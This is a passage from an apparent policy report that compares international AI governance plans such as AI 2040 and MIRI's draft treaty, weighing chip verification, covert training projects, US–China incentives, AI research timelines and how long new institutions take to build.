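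Planners worry less about small devices. The largest successful training run on scattered computers reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all phones and computers in the world, too many to organise in secret.

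The more serious gap is in specialised chips. In the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s' worth of chips are the first to make declarations. Within a year the system accounts for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100s' worth. By then each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, puts the untraceable share at 1.5%.

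If 0.001% is 2,800 H100s, then 1% is 2.8 million. Running together at full speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten hours, which is 100 times the most that MIRI's draft would allow for a training run. A real covert project would be much less efficient, since smugglers hold some of the missing chips, some chips no longer work, and gathering the rest in one building would make them easy to notice. But even a tenth of them could train a dangerous model within days.

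The team argues that a covert project would still be too slow. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, even if the government had prepared well. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI for its research unnoticed. Alexander reports the team's estimate that a cheat would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The team is less sure of this than the summaries suggest. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

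MIRI's plan fails if a covert project builds superintelligence at all, so it starts from a very low limit of 16 chips. *AI 2040* can tolerate more hidden chips because a secret project has to catch up with legal AI, which keeps improving. But the pause in 2035 would stop that improvement, and the 1% would matter more the longer the pause lasted.

### How much of this works

| Task | State in late 2026 |
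|---|---|
| Finding very large data centres | Possible now, with satellites and records of electricity use |
| Tracing chips through sales records | Possible now, if governments order companies to hand the records over |
| Counting chips on site | Possible now, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Recording and re-running a sample of the work | Engineers are building a small pilot |
| Monitoring thousands of chips without leaking secrets | Unproven; much of the work is late or has not begun |
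| Chips that report their own use and resist tampering by a state | Years away, although simpler security features are already common |

The hardware company Amodo, which runs the pilot, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is testing network taps and re-running work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. A rack is a sensible place to start, but an agreement would have to cover sites with hundreds of thousands of chips, whose owners have a strong reason to cheat.

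Alexander thinks monitoring technology of this kind could be ready in one or two years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure versions could be ready in months. Governments would then have to replace old chips or add new parts to them, which the MIRI team hopes would take one to two years. Until they finish, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the buildings.

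The project is less optimistic about its verification plan than Alexander is. Friedman reports that the project says many essential systems do not yet exist, and that core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. The same is true of protection against *side channels*, such as variations in power use that can reveal what a chip is working on. Yet the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

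A lack of tested designs is a bigger obstacle to monitoring than money. The first set of monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo. But Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested under attack. A device that works in laboratory tests may fail after a foreign intelligence service has had unsupervised access to it for a month.

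In the Oxford paper *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is optimistic about finding workable methods but sees severe political obstacles to regulating the details of AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. This supports both plans' focus on data centres. Harack also argues that research and policy work now can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security.

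### When the two governments disagree

Suppose the monitors work and show China using a new training method that American officials think is dangerous and Chinese officials think is fine. In *AI 2040*, the method becomes unacceptable if most nations, weighted by their "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

The LessWrong essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that this is hardly a procedure, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Governments sign agreements partly to settle disputes without a contest of strength, as members of the World Trade Organization do. Under this plan, each side would give its main rival the ability to cripple its economy, so it would want to know exactly what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of the data centres.

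The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks. Radar can show whether a missile is in the air, but the warning that AI is about to escape control might be a disagreement among experts. Without a clear signal, a government has to worry that its rival will act by mistake or use AI safety as an excuse. If one country's economy depended less on AI than the other's, its government might gain from destroying both sides' chips.

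One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. The writer said that publishing research and making data centres vulnerable would be a big improvement even if governments had to "muddle through" the rest, and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the deal would resemble American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War more than a signed treaty, because the two governments stayed in constant contact and planned together despite their hostility.

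The wartime allies' constant contact is a good model of how officials might work once they agree on the danger. But the allies had the same enemy and could see where its armies were. The two governments may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous at all, and constant contact will not necessarily settle that.

MIRI's draft has more procedure, including a process for resolving disputes and rules for what happens if there is no agreement. If one inspector refuses to approve a training run, the run does not happen, which is the safe outcome. The result is less safe when a new algorithm makes the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations too high. The director-general can lower the ceiling immediately, but the old one returns after 30 days unless both governments approve the change. The old ceiling then becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve further.

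Inspections without notice raise a similar problem. Read alone, the draft's article on governance would let either government block an inspection of its own territory, because the Executive Council must approve these "challenge inspections" and its decisions require consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI borrows the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no member has ever requested one. Copying the convention's rule would improve MIRI's draft, but a government would still have to be willing to request an inspection.

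Officials can also ignore good evidence. The essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the verification scheme as unusually rigorous but sees a weakness in the people who receive its findings. A companion post, *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, points out that the evidence can appear "and the people in charge can still explain it away". A president who had promised voters a decade of rapid growth would have a strong reason to look for an innocent explanation for an alarming test result.

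Making research public partly answers this objection. Rival companies and independent experts would see the same evidence and could embarrass a government that ignored it. But they couldn't force it to act, and they would see only the legal projects. MIRI's draft relies more on confidential reports to two governments, so officials would have fewer critics to answer.

Public research also carries a risk. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that somebody might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI would run on modest hardware, and then no control over data centres would help. The commenter wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another. Kokotajlo answered that the plan slows algorithmic progress in other ways, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant noted that if only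 Washington and Beijing had such an algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out. Secrecy may therefore delay the breakthrough but would make the deal less stable once it came.

### The power to watch everyone

Inspectors who can see what every large data centre is doing could also learn a great deal about the people who use it. The critic on LessWrong considers this one of the worst features of *AI 2040*. If companies, engineers and politicians all work through AI, anyone with access to the computers running it could see almost everything they do. The plan includes a promise that data centres will not keep some customers' data, but this covers only part of the world's computing power, and nothing in the deal would punish a government for dropping it. Users would have few alternatives, because the plan also bans new advanced models that people can download and run themselves.

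The team replied that surveillance would probably be worse in the other futures it considers, where fewer companies and countries have frontier AI and the public knows less about it. It added that the deal would still work reasonably well with stronger privacy rules and without the ban on downloadable models. A second critic in the same discussion was unconvinced, arguing that any plan that spreads power has a similar version without the inconvenient safeguards, and that the governments carrying out the plan would prefer that version.

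MIRI's researchers likewise acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more. Both replies fairly compare the plan with a bad alternative, but they leave open who would stop the two strongest members from weakening the rules together. Smaller countries might object, but in MIRI's draft they have no vote on the Executive Council unless the Council admits them, and in *AI 2040* their votes carry little weight.

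### Would China want it?

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept a deal because China is behind in AI and fears American domination. A critic on LessWrong doubts this. China's models may be eight months behind, but the country leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident rising power might not believe that a gap of a few months threatens its survival, even if it did.

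Researchers who study China add another reason for doubt. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, human-level general AI is less central to the thinking of China's leading developers than it is in America, and the Chinese government treats AI mainly as a means to economic growth. Friedman argues that even if Chinese leaders fully understood the danger, they might still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a system that exposes their research and limits their armed forces.

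The scenario's writer conceded that if China caught up, or did not think a short lead could be fatal, this would "significantly" undermine the case for Chinese agreement. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does.

This reply explains why one side would want a deal at any given moment, but both must want it at the same time. As the American lead grows, China becomes more interested in a deal and the United States less. Friedman similarly argues that sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up would attract Beijing for the same reasons that they would repel Washington. Both governments might want a deal when neither is sure who is ahead, or when both fear AI more than each other, but that may not happen early enough.

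Friedman's better-known complaint, that the scenario assumes each country has the other's strengths, also applies to MIRI's draft. The draft would need China to let American inspectors into sensitive buildings, and the United States to register and consolidate privately owned chips within 120 days. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take property for public use and compensate the owners, as the Constitution allows. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as notifications, access to declared civilian sites, outside arbitration and agreed notice periods for withdrawal. MIRI's draft, which starts in stages, is closer to this approach than *AI 2040* is.

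The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction, suggesting in August 2026 that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Kokotajlo argues that this would also slow Chinese AI development, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. The first step would not need China's consent, though the US government would still have to be willing to take it.

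### If the deal collapses

Alexander gives two precedents for how long such a deal might last. The American–Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons lasted for decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran began to fail after barely two years.

If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if it had never made it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan in *AI 2040* to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The plan pauses the most dangerous research but lets countries keep building data centres. In the scenario, the world's AI computing power grows from about 280 million H100s' worth in 2029 to 60 billion in 2034. If the deal failed in 2034, the race would restart with more than 200 times as much computing power as in 2029.

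The team recognises the problem, which is why it would put data centres where a rival can destroy them. But this works only if governments would destroy the most valuable things they own. Friedman worries about the opposite error, in which a false alarm leads one side to attack before it loses the chance. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host likely targets.

A simpler solution is to build fewer chips. In the discussion under the team's announcement, one participant suggested limiting the supply of computing power while algorithms slowly improved, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years. MIRI's draft avoids some of the difficulty by forbidding all large training runs, but it leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues admit that a country breaking the agreement might therefore need little time to build superintelligence, whereas without chips it could need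 a decade.

### The odds

The *AI 2040* team does not expect its plan to happen. Five members put the chance at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto, who went through the supplement containing the estimates. They give a race at nearly full speed a 25% to 50% chance. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports 5% to 20%, but for "Plan A (or something like it)", a broader event that ought to be more likely. For the plan itself, 3% to 15% is the better range to quote.

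Friedman also reports the team's estimate that an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 3% to 15%, the chance that governments adopt an agreement and it lasts ten years without serious impairment is about 2% to 8%.

These are guesses, and Eli Lifland, who wrote the supplement, says he is "very much not confident" in its precise numbers. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% if the United States attempts the plan and 25% if it races, so even a small increase in the chance of a deal would be valuable. But a company that races today because it expects a deal later would be relying on a deal that its own designers consider unlikely.

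### What exists in December 2026

Several international bodies now discuss AI, and none of them can enter a data centre or forbid a training run.

| Body or process | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess evidence and publish reports | Access to companies' secrets; power to recommend binding rules |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments together to talk | Inspectors and power to set limits |
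| US–China dialogue | Exchange views and share news of incidents | A mandate to limit or inspect either side's AI |
| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | Promote cooperation, shared standards and access for poorer countries | American support; inspectors and power to forbid |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts write reports that are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, so they can't examine the military projects that rival governments would most want to know about. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

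On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments would still have to agree to let inspectors in. The UN Security Council could in principle order a halt, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A UN route therefore also depends on the two governments that MIRI puts on its Executive Council.

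China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the new organisation in July 2025 and suggested basing it in Shanghai. *AI 2040* and MIRI's draft give poorer countries little say, and the new organisation might help them get more. But China presented it as a body for cooperation and development, so giving it inspectors would mean changing its purpose. The US government is also unlikely to let an organisation based in Shanghai inspect American companies.

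Direct talks between the US and Chinese governments are the closest thing to a start on such a body. Before they agreed on the dialogue in September, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* described them as further apart on AI governance than at any time in the past decade. Unofficial talks between researchers had continued. CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, has held 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, and the two have published reports on what each side means by common AI terms. This work is slow and modest, but officials need to agree on what a "training run" is before they can write an enforceable limit on one.

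Friedman's gradual approach would also include the incident channel. A first test will be whether either government uses it to report an embarrassing accident of its own. If they don't tell each other about accidents, they are unlikely to open their data centres.

Engineers can do some of the work on verification before diplomats reach an agreement. The American think tank IFP recommends that the federal centre for testing AI join with companies to build and test verification technology, and eventually run a data centre whose work outsiders can fully check. The government could develop the technology on its own territory with its own contractors, then invite Chinese engineers to try to cheat it.

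## Whether the actors can be built in time

To judge whether an actor could be built in time, a planner has to compare the date it could be ready with its *needed-by date*, after which it would be too late to do its part in the plan. The date it could be ready depends on its *build time*, which runs from the decision to create the actor until it can do its job.

In most of the plans, the actors have to be ready shortly before AI can do AI research without people. After that, AI might improve too fast for a new institution to keep up. The exact deadline depends on the actor's job. A developer's defences have to be ready before it trains a model that foreign governments would make it a top priority to steal. Inspectors have to be in place before anyone starts the training run they are supposed to forbid.

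### How soon the plans need them

In late July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In early November METR published an estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, and days later Kokotajlo and the rest of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, meaning one that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

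The new forecast fits poorly with the group's own plan, *AI 2040*. In that plan, an American president proposes the deal with China in 2029, about two years after the group now expects AI to take over AI research. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause first, with an international agreement to follow.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

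People who accept the figure still disagree about how much AI is helping individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the effect from the doubling. Computing power for training has not grown faster than before, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must be four to nine times as effective as before. Cotra guesses that the gain is now about tenfold, because the easiest discoveries are gone. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in informal polls.

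Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds gains of that size implausible. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's researchers would still have had the older model, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

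Tadepalli also argues that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. A system could outperform every AI researcher and still lack the data to master other kinds of work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, since a shortage of computers for experiments might still slow it down. An inspectorate meant to stop AI from taking over AI research therefore has to be in place before that research is automated, while a coalition meant to share the benefits of superintelligence may have longer.

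Some forecasts are slower. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes deliberately conservative assumptions and gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Both predate METR's work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz had seen that work when he wrote *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), and still thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. But he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

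The AI Futures Project forecasts carefully, yet it moved its timelines by more than a year in both directions within twelve months. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's horizon for superintelligence was then 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). These are different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable. But an institution that takes five years to build can't be redesigned every quarter to match the latest forecast.

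Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

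Todd's results are a reason to lean towards the earlier dates, but not to bring every new forecast forward by the size of the old error. Many forecasters have already corrected themselves, and Todd's own predictions improved after the end of 2025. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on employment and GDP by now. Faster progress in AI has so far not sped up everything else, which makes it harder to build institutions in time.

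### How long institutions take

None of the four actors has an exact precedent. The table lists some of the closest ones. Times run from the first official step because a planner in 2026 would be starting there or earlier.

| Institution | First official step | Founding | First effective operation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | October 1939, a US committee on uranium | August 1942 | July 1945, first bomb test | Almost 6 years |
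| Atomic authority in the Baruch Plan | June 1946, US proposal to the UN | Never | Never | – |
| CERN | June 1950, UNESCO resolution | September 1954 | August 1957, first accelerator | 7 years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953, speech by President Eisenhower | July 1957 | Early 1960s, first inspections | About 8 years |
| Intelsat | July 1961, statement by President Kennedy | August 1964 | June 1965, first commercial service | 4 years |
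| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 1980, working group in Geneva | April 1997 | June 1997, first inspections | 17 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994, start of negotiations | Signed from 1996, still not in force | Monitoring works; no inspections | Almost 33 years so far |
| UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | April 2023, announcement of a taskforce | November 2023 | May 2024, first published test results | 1 year |

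Estimates of how long such a project takes depend heavily on when the count starts. The three years usually given for the Manhattan Project leave out nearly three years of committees before the Army took over. If the United States decided on a national AI project in early 2027 and it moved as fast as the Manhattan Project did after the Army took over, it would produce its first major result in early 2030.

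The British institute was quick to set up because one government could hire experts without negotiating a treaty or passing a law. It also started without any power to compel companies. Intelsat, which Forethought takes as the model for its international AI project, was quick because an American company had already ordered the first satellite when the members signed, and because they began work under an interim agreement. The permanent agreement took effect only in 1973. Starting under an interim agreement would be useful for an AI project too, but countries did not have to give up weapons or admit inspectors to join Intelsat.

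The chemical weapons inspectors started work within about two months of their treaty taking effect, because a preparatory commission had spent four years getting ready. Negotiating and ratifying the treaty took up most of the 17 years. The test-ban treaty shows even more clearly that the technical work can move faster than the political work. Its monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that haven't. Until it takes effect, its inspectors have no right to visit a suspected test site.

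The Baruch Plan is the nearest precedent for an international body that could forbid dangerous AI. In 1946 the United States proposed that a UN authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country, and punish violations, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and refused to give up its veto. The talks broke down in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The plan failed over who would take the first irreversible step, even though the leading country was offering to limit its own advantage and everyone knew, a year after Hiroshima, that atomic bombs were dangerous.

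Averaging the completed times in the table would make institution-building look easier than it is. The Baruch authority never opened and the full test-ban regime is not complete, so neither has a build time to include. Suppose governments propose ten bodies, and four begin work after an average of six years while the others never do. The average build time is six years, but on that record a new proposal has a 40% chance of ever working and a smaller chance of working within six years. The Baruch Plan is also unusually well known for a failure. Most failed proposals leave no staff, headquarters or official history, so a historian looking for precedents finds mainly proposals that succeeded.

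On the other hand, governments were seldom in a hurry to ban chemical weapons or build particle accelerators, so the slow cases may overstate how long frightened governments would take.

Delays can continue after a law passes. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, AI would have taken over AI research by then. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, but it mainly requires companies to publish and report things they already know.

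The European Union took even longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Such delays give companies time to comply and allow time to train auditors. If Illinois had required audits from January 2027, it would have had trouble finding qualified people to do them.

### The chance of being in time

Nobody knows either date, so the comparison has to use probabilities. If the two dates don't affect each other, the chance that an actor is ready in time is

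P(in time) = Σ P(needed in year *t*) × P(ready by year *t*),

where Σ means adding up the results for every year in which the plan might need the actor. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Year the plan needs the actor | Chance that this is the year | Chance that the actor is ready by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 2030 | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| 2033 | 20% | 35% | 7% |
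| 2036 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.5% |

The actor has about a 20% chance of being ready in time. If it then has a 50% chance of working as intended, the chance of success is about 10%. Most of the 20% comes from the last two rows, although there is only a 30% chance that the plan will have that much time. A planner who uses these estimates is relying mostly on slow AI progress, perhaps without realising it.

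The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | In time | In time and works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Builders save a year, or AI takes a year longer | 25% | 13% |
| The chance of working rises from 50% to 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Later need: 5%, 20%, 45% and 30% for the same four years | 34% | 17% |
| Earlier need: 50% in 2027, 20% in 2028, 20% in 2030 and 10% in 2033, with a 1% chance of readiness by 2027 | 8% | 4% |

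Whether the actors can be built in time depends most on when they are needed. Success is about four times as likely with the late needed-by date as with the early one, and current forecasts of that date differ by about as much as those two dates do. Delaying AI by a year helps exactly as much as building the actors a year faster, because only the gap between when they are ready and when they are needed matters.

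Quality also matters, so saving time can lower the overall chance of success. Suppose founders could save a year by skipping most of the training, but this cut the chance of the actor working from 50% to 35%. The chance of success would then be 25% × 35%, or about 9%, slightly lower than if they had taken the extra year.

The formula fails when the two dates influence each other. Suppose AI is equally likely to reach the dangerous point in 2028 or 2034, and an inspectorate is equally likely to be ready in 2027 or 2032. If the dates are independent, the inspectorate has a 75% chance of being ready in time, because it is late only if AI reaches the dangerous point in 2028 and the inspectorate isn't ready until 2032. The chance rises to 100% if fast AI frightens governments into building quickly and they build slowly only when AI is slow. It falls to 50% if fast AI makes rival governments too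 suspicious to cooperate, so that they build slowly when AI is fast and quickly when it is slow.

A planner can deal with this by asking, for each row of the table, how likely the actor is to be ready *given that the plan needs it in that year*. This is harder when the actor itself changes the date by which it is needed. A half-finished inspectorate that slows a few large training runs gives itself more time to finish. A national project that gathers all the country's chips and researchers may bring the dangerous point closer. Even talk of a future limit could make developers rush to train their next model before the limit takes effect. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI, so the forecasts no longer apply once any of the actors starts to do its job.

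### Whether a crisis would speed things up

Several institutions have appeared within a year of a disaster or near miss. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded an organisation by December to inspect one another's plants. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline by the end of the following August. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, a convention requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents took effect that October. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and within a year it had hired tens of thousands of people and taken over passenger screening at American airports.

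Other crises have produced much less. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed even after Hiroshima. In December 2021, during covid, governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted a text in May 2025 but left one of the most disputed parts, on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them, for a later annex.

In the quick cases, one government or industry could act by itself, or rivals promised only to talk to each other. In the slow cases, governments had to give up control over something valuable. Judging by these cases, a crisis could quickly produce a national AI project, an arrangement for American companies to inspect each other, or a duty to report accidents. It would be much less likely to produce a body that can enter Chinese and American data centres and forbid activities it finds there.

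A crisis also has to come early enough to leave time to build the actor. If an AI system caused serious damage in 2028 and an agency was needed by 2030, one that took a year to build could still be ready in time, but one that took eight years wouldn't be ready until 2036. Sometimes the crisis would be the event that the actor was supposed to prevent. For example, the theft of a frontier model's weights might lead every company to pay for better security, but the thief would still have the weights.

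Alarm also won't necessarily lead governments to cooperate. A government that blamed a rival for an attack by an AI system might start a race instead of negotiating. Cooperation is easier to choose if trained staff are already available, as the chemical weapons inspectors were.

### Whether AI could do part of the work

AI could speed up some of the work of building an institution by drafting rules, looking for loopholes in them, studying satellite images and writing the software that inspectors use. It can also forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, which used to take a team of superforecasters weeks and cost thousands of dollars. But designers of institutions mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as whether inspections would go ahead if each government could veto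 them, and Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges.

The rest of the work can go only as fast as people can. Legislators have to persuade one another, governments have to decide whether to trust a rival, and inspectors have to gain experience. Kokotajlo makes this point about society in general in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. Even if AI systems think a hundred times as fast as people, society can change only as fast as people adapt, although good AI assistants will help them adapt faster than they do now.

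Suppose an institution would normally take eight years to build, and AI can do half of the work ten times as fast. The build time falls to 4 + 0.4, or 4.4 years. If AI also doubles the pace of AI research, eight years of progress takes four, and the institution is still late. The builders keep pace only if AI speeds up their work at least as much as it speeds up AI research. That seems unlikely at present, because AI research happens mostly on computers and its results are quick to check, while it can take years to learn whether a treaty works.

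A new regulator may also have trouble trusting the best AI systems, because they belong to the companies it would have to regulate. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt an inspection plan written by an American model. The American and Chinese governments could each use their own models to look for flaws in the same draft, which would be slower but easier to accept.

### The four actors compared

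The dates below are rough estimates based on the precedents and each actor's current state. They assume that someone with the necessary authority decides in early 2027 to build the actor.

| Actor | What could be ready by 2028 or 2029 | What would probably take until the 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Secure developer with a usable lead | Much better security; an agreed slowdown among American companies | Reliable protection against the top-priority operations of the strongest states |
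| National project | A merged project with money, chips and the companies' researchers | Experienced officials who can overrule those researchers; checks that have survived a test |
| Bloc of democracies | Joint controls on chips; shared testing of models | A real share of control over American AI |
| International body | Incident reports; visits to declared data centres | Power to inspect anywhere and forbid training |

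If AI takes over AI research in 2027, none of these actors will be ready in the form that the plans describe. Only people who are already in charge, such as company heads and the American president, could still make decisions in time, but the published plans give most of the work to institutions.

The developer needs the least building of the four actors. Its security depends on engineering that has already begun, but the most ambitious target for SL5, about May 2028, is only for making it available. Companies would still have to adopt it. An agreed slowdown could come sooner, because it needs only a few companies and the government's permission. Two events would show that this actor is emerging: a waiver from competition law for safety agreements by mid-2027, and at least one company running its strongest model in a facility built to SL5 by the end of 2028. If neither happens by its date,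 planners should assume that no developer can stop a determined state from stealing its best model or is in a position to pause.

A national project is the most likely of the new actors to appear in time, because one government could create it after a single alarming event. It is also the most likely to take a bad form, because the US government could merge the AI companies within a year but could hardly train independent safety officials or establish trustworthy checks that quickly. If Congress hasn't greatly enlarged the federal testing centre by the end of 2027, or if it funds a project without giving anyone outside it the power to refuse a training run, the project will probably be strong before anyone can restrain it.

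The democracies already coordinate chip supplies and sign declarations, and they could quickly do more of both. Forming a bloc that shares control over the most powerful AI would require negotiating something like Intelsat with an American government that needs its allies less as its AI improves. Such a bloc will probably come too late unless an interim agreement comes first. By the end of 2027, the allies should have joint export rules that Washington can't change alone, or the right to place their own experts on American evaluation teams. If they have neither, a plan shouldn't count on them to restrain the United States.

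An international body with the power to forbid training is the least likely to be ready in time. Even if it took half as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency to start inspections, it would start them in 2031. A smaller arrangement between Washington and Beijing could come years earlier, and the test ban is a precedent for building the monitoring before the treaty is complete. The first sign of progress would be either government reporting an accident of its own through the new channel during 2027. A stronger sign would be American and Chinese engineers jointly testing inspection equipment in a working data centre by the end of 2028.

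Planners also need signs of how soon the actors will be needed. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and AI is a plausible cause. Before its public offering, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold too. Outsiders can also check whether OpenAI meets its internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

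## Plans that depend less on missing actors

Planners who doubt that the four actors will be ready in time can write plans that depend on them less. They can ask governments to build capacity now and decide later how to use it, or spread the work over several routes so that one missing actor doesn't make the whole plan fail. They can also rely on companies and governments behaving roughly as they do today. All three approaches still require work that nobody is doing yet.

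### Building the capacity first

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments prepare to regulate AI without first settling whether they should. Winter and Bullock, who both work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to act.

They assume that AI that matters as much as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the necessary institutions takes years. If so, preparing in vain does far less harm than being unprepared, so they would pay for a measure that had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They are much more cautious about measures that slow innovation.

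Their proposals include:

- **Reporting.** Developers would tell a federal agency about their safety tests and security. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it.
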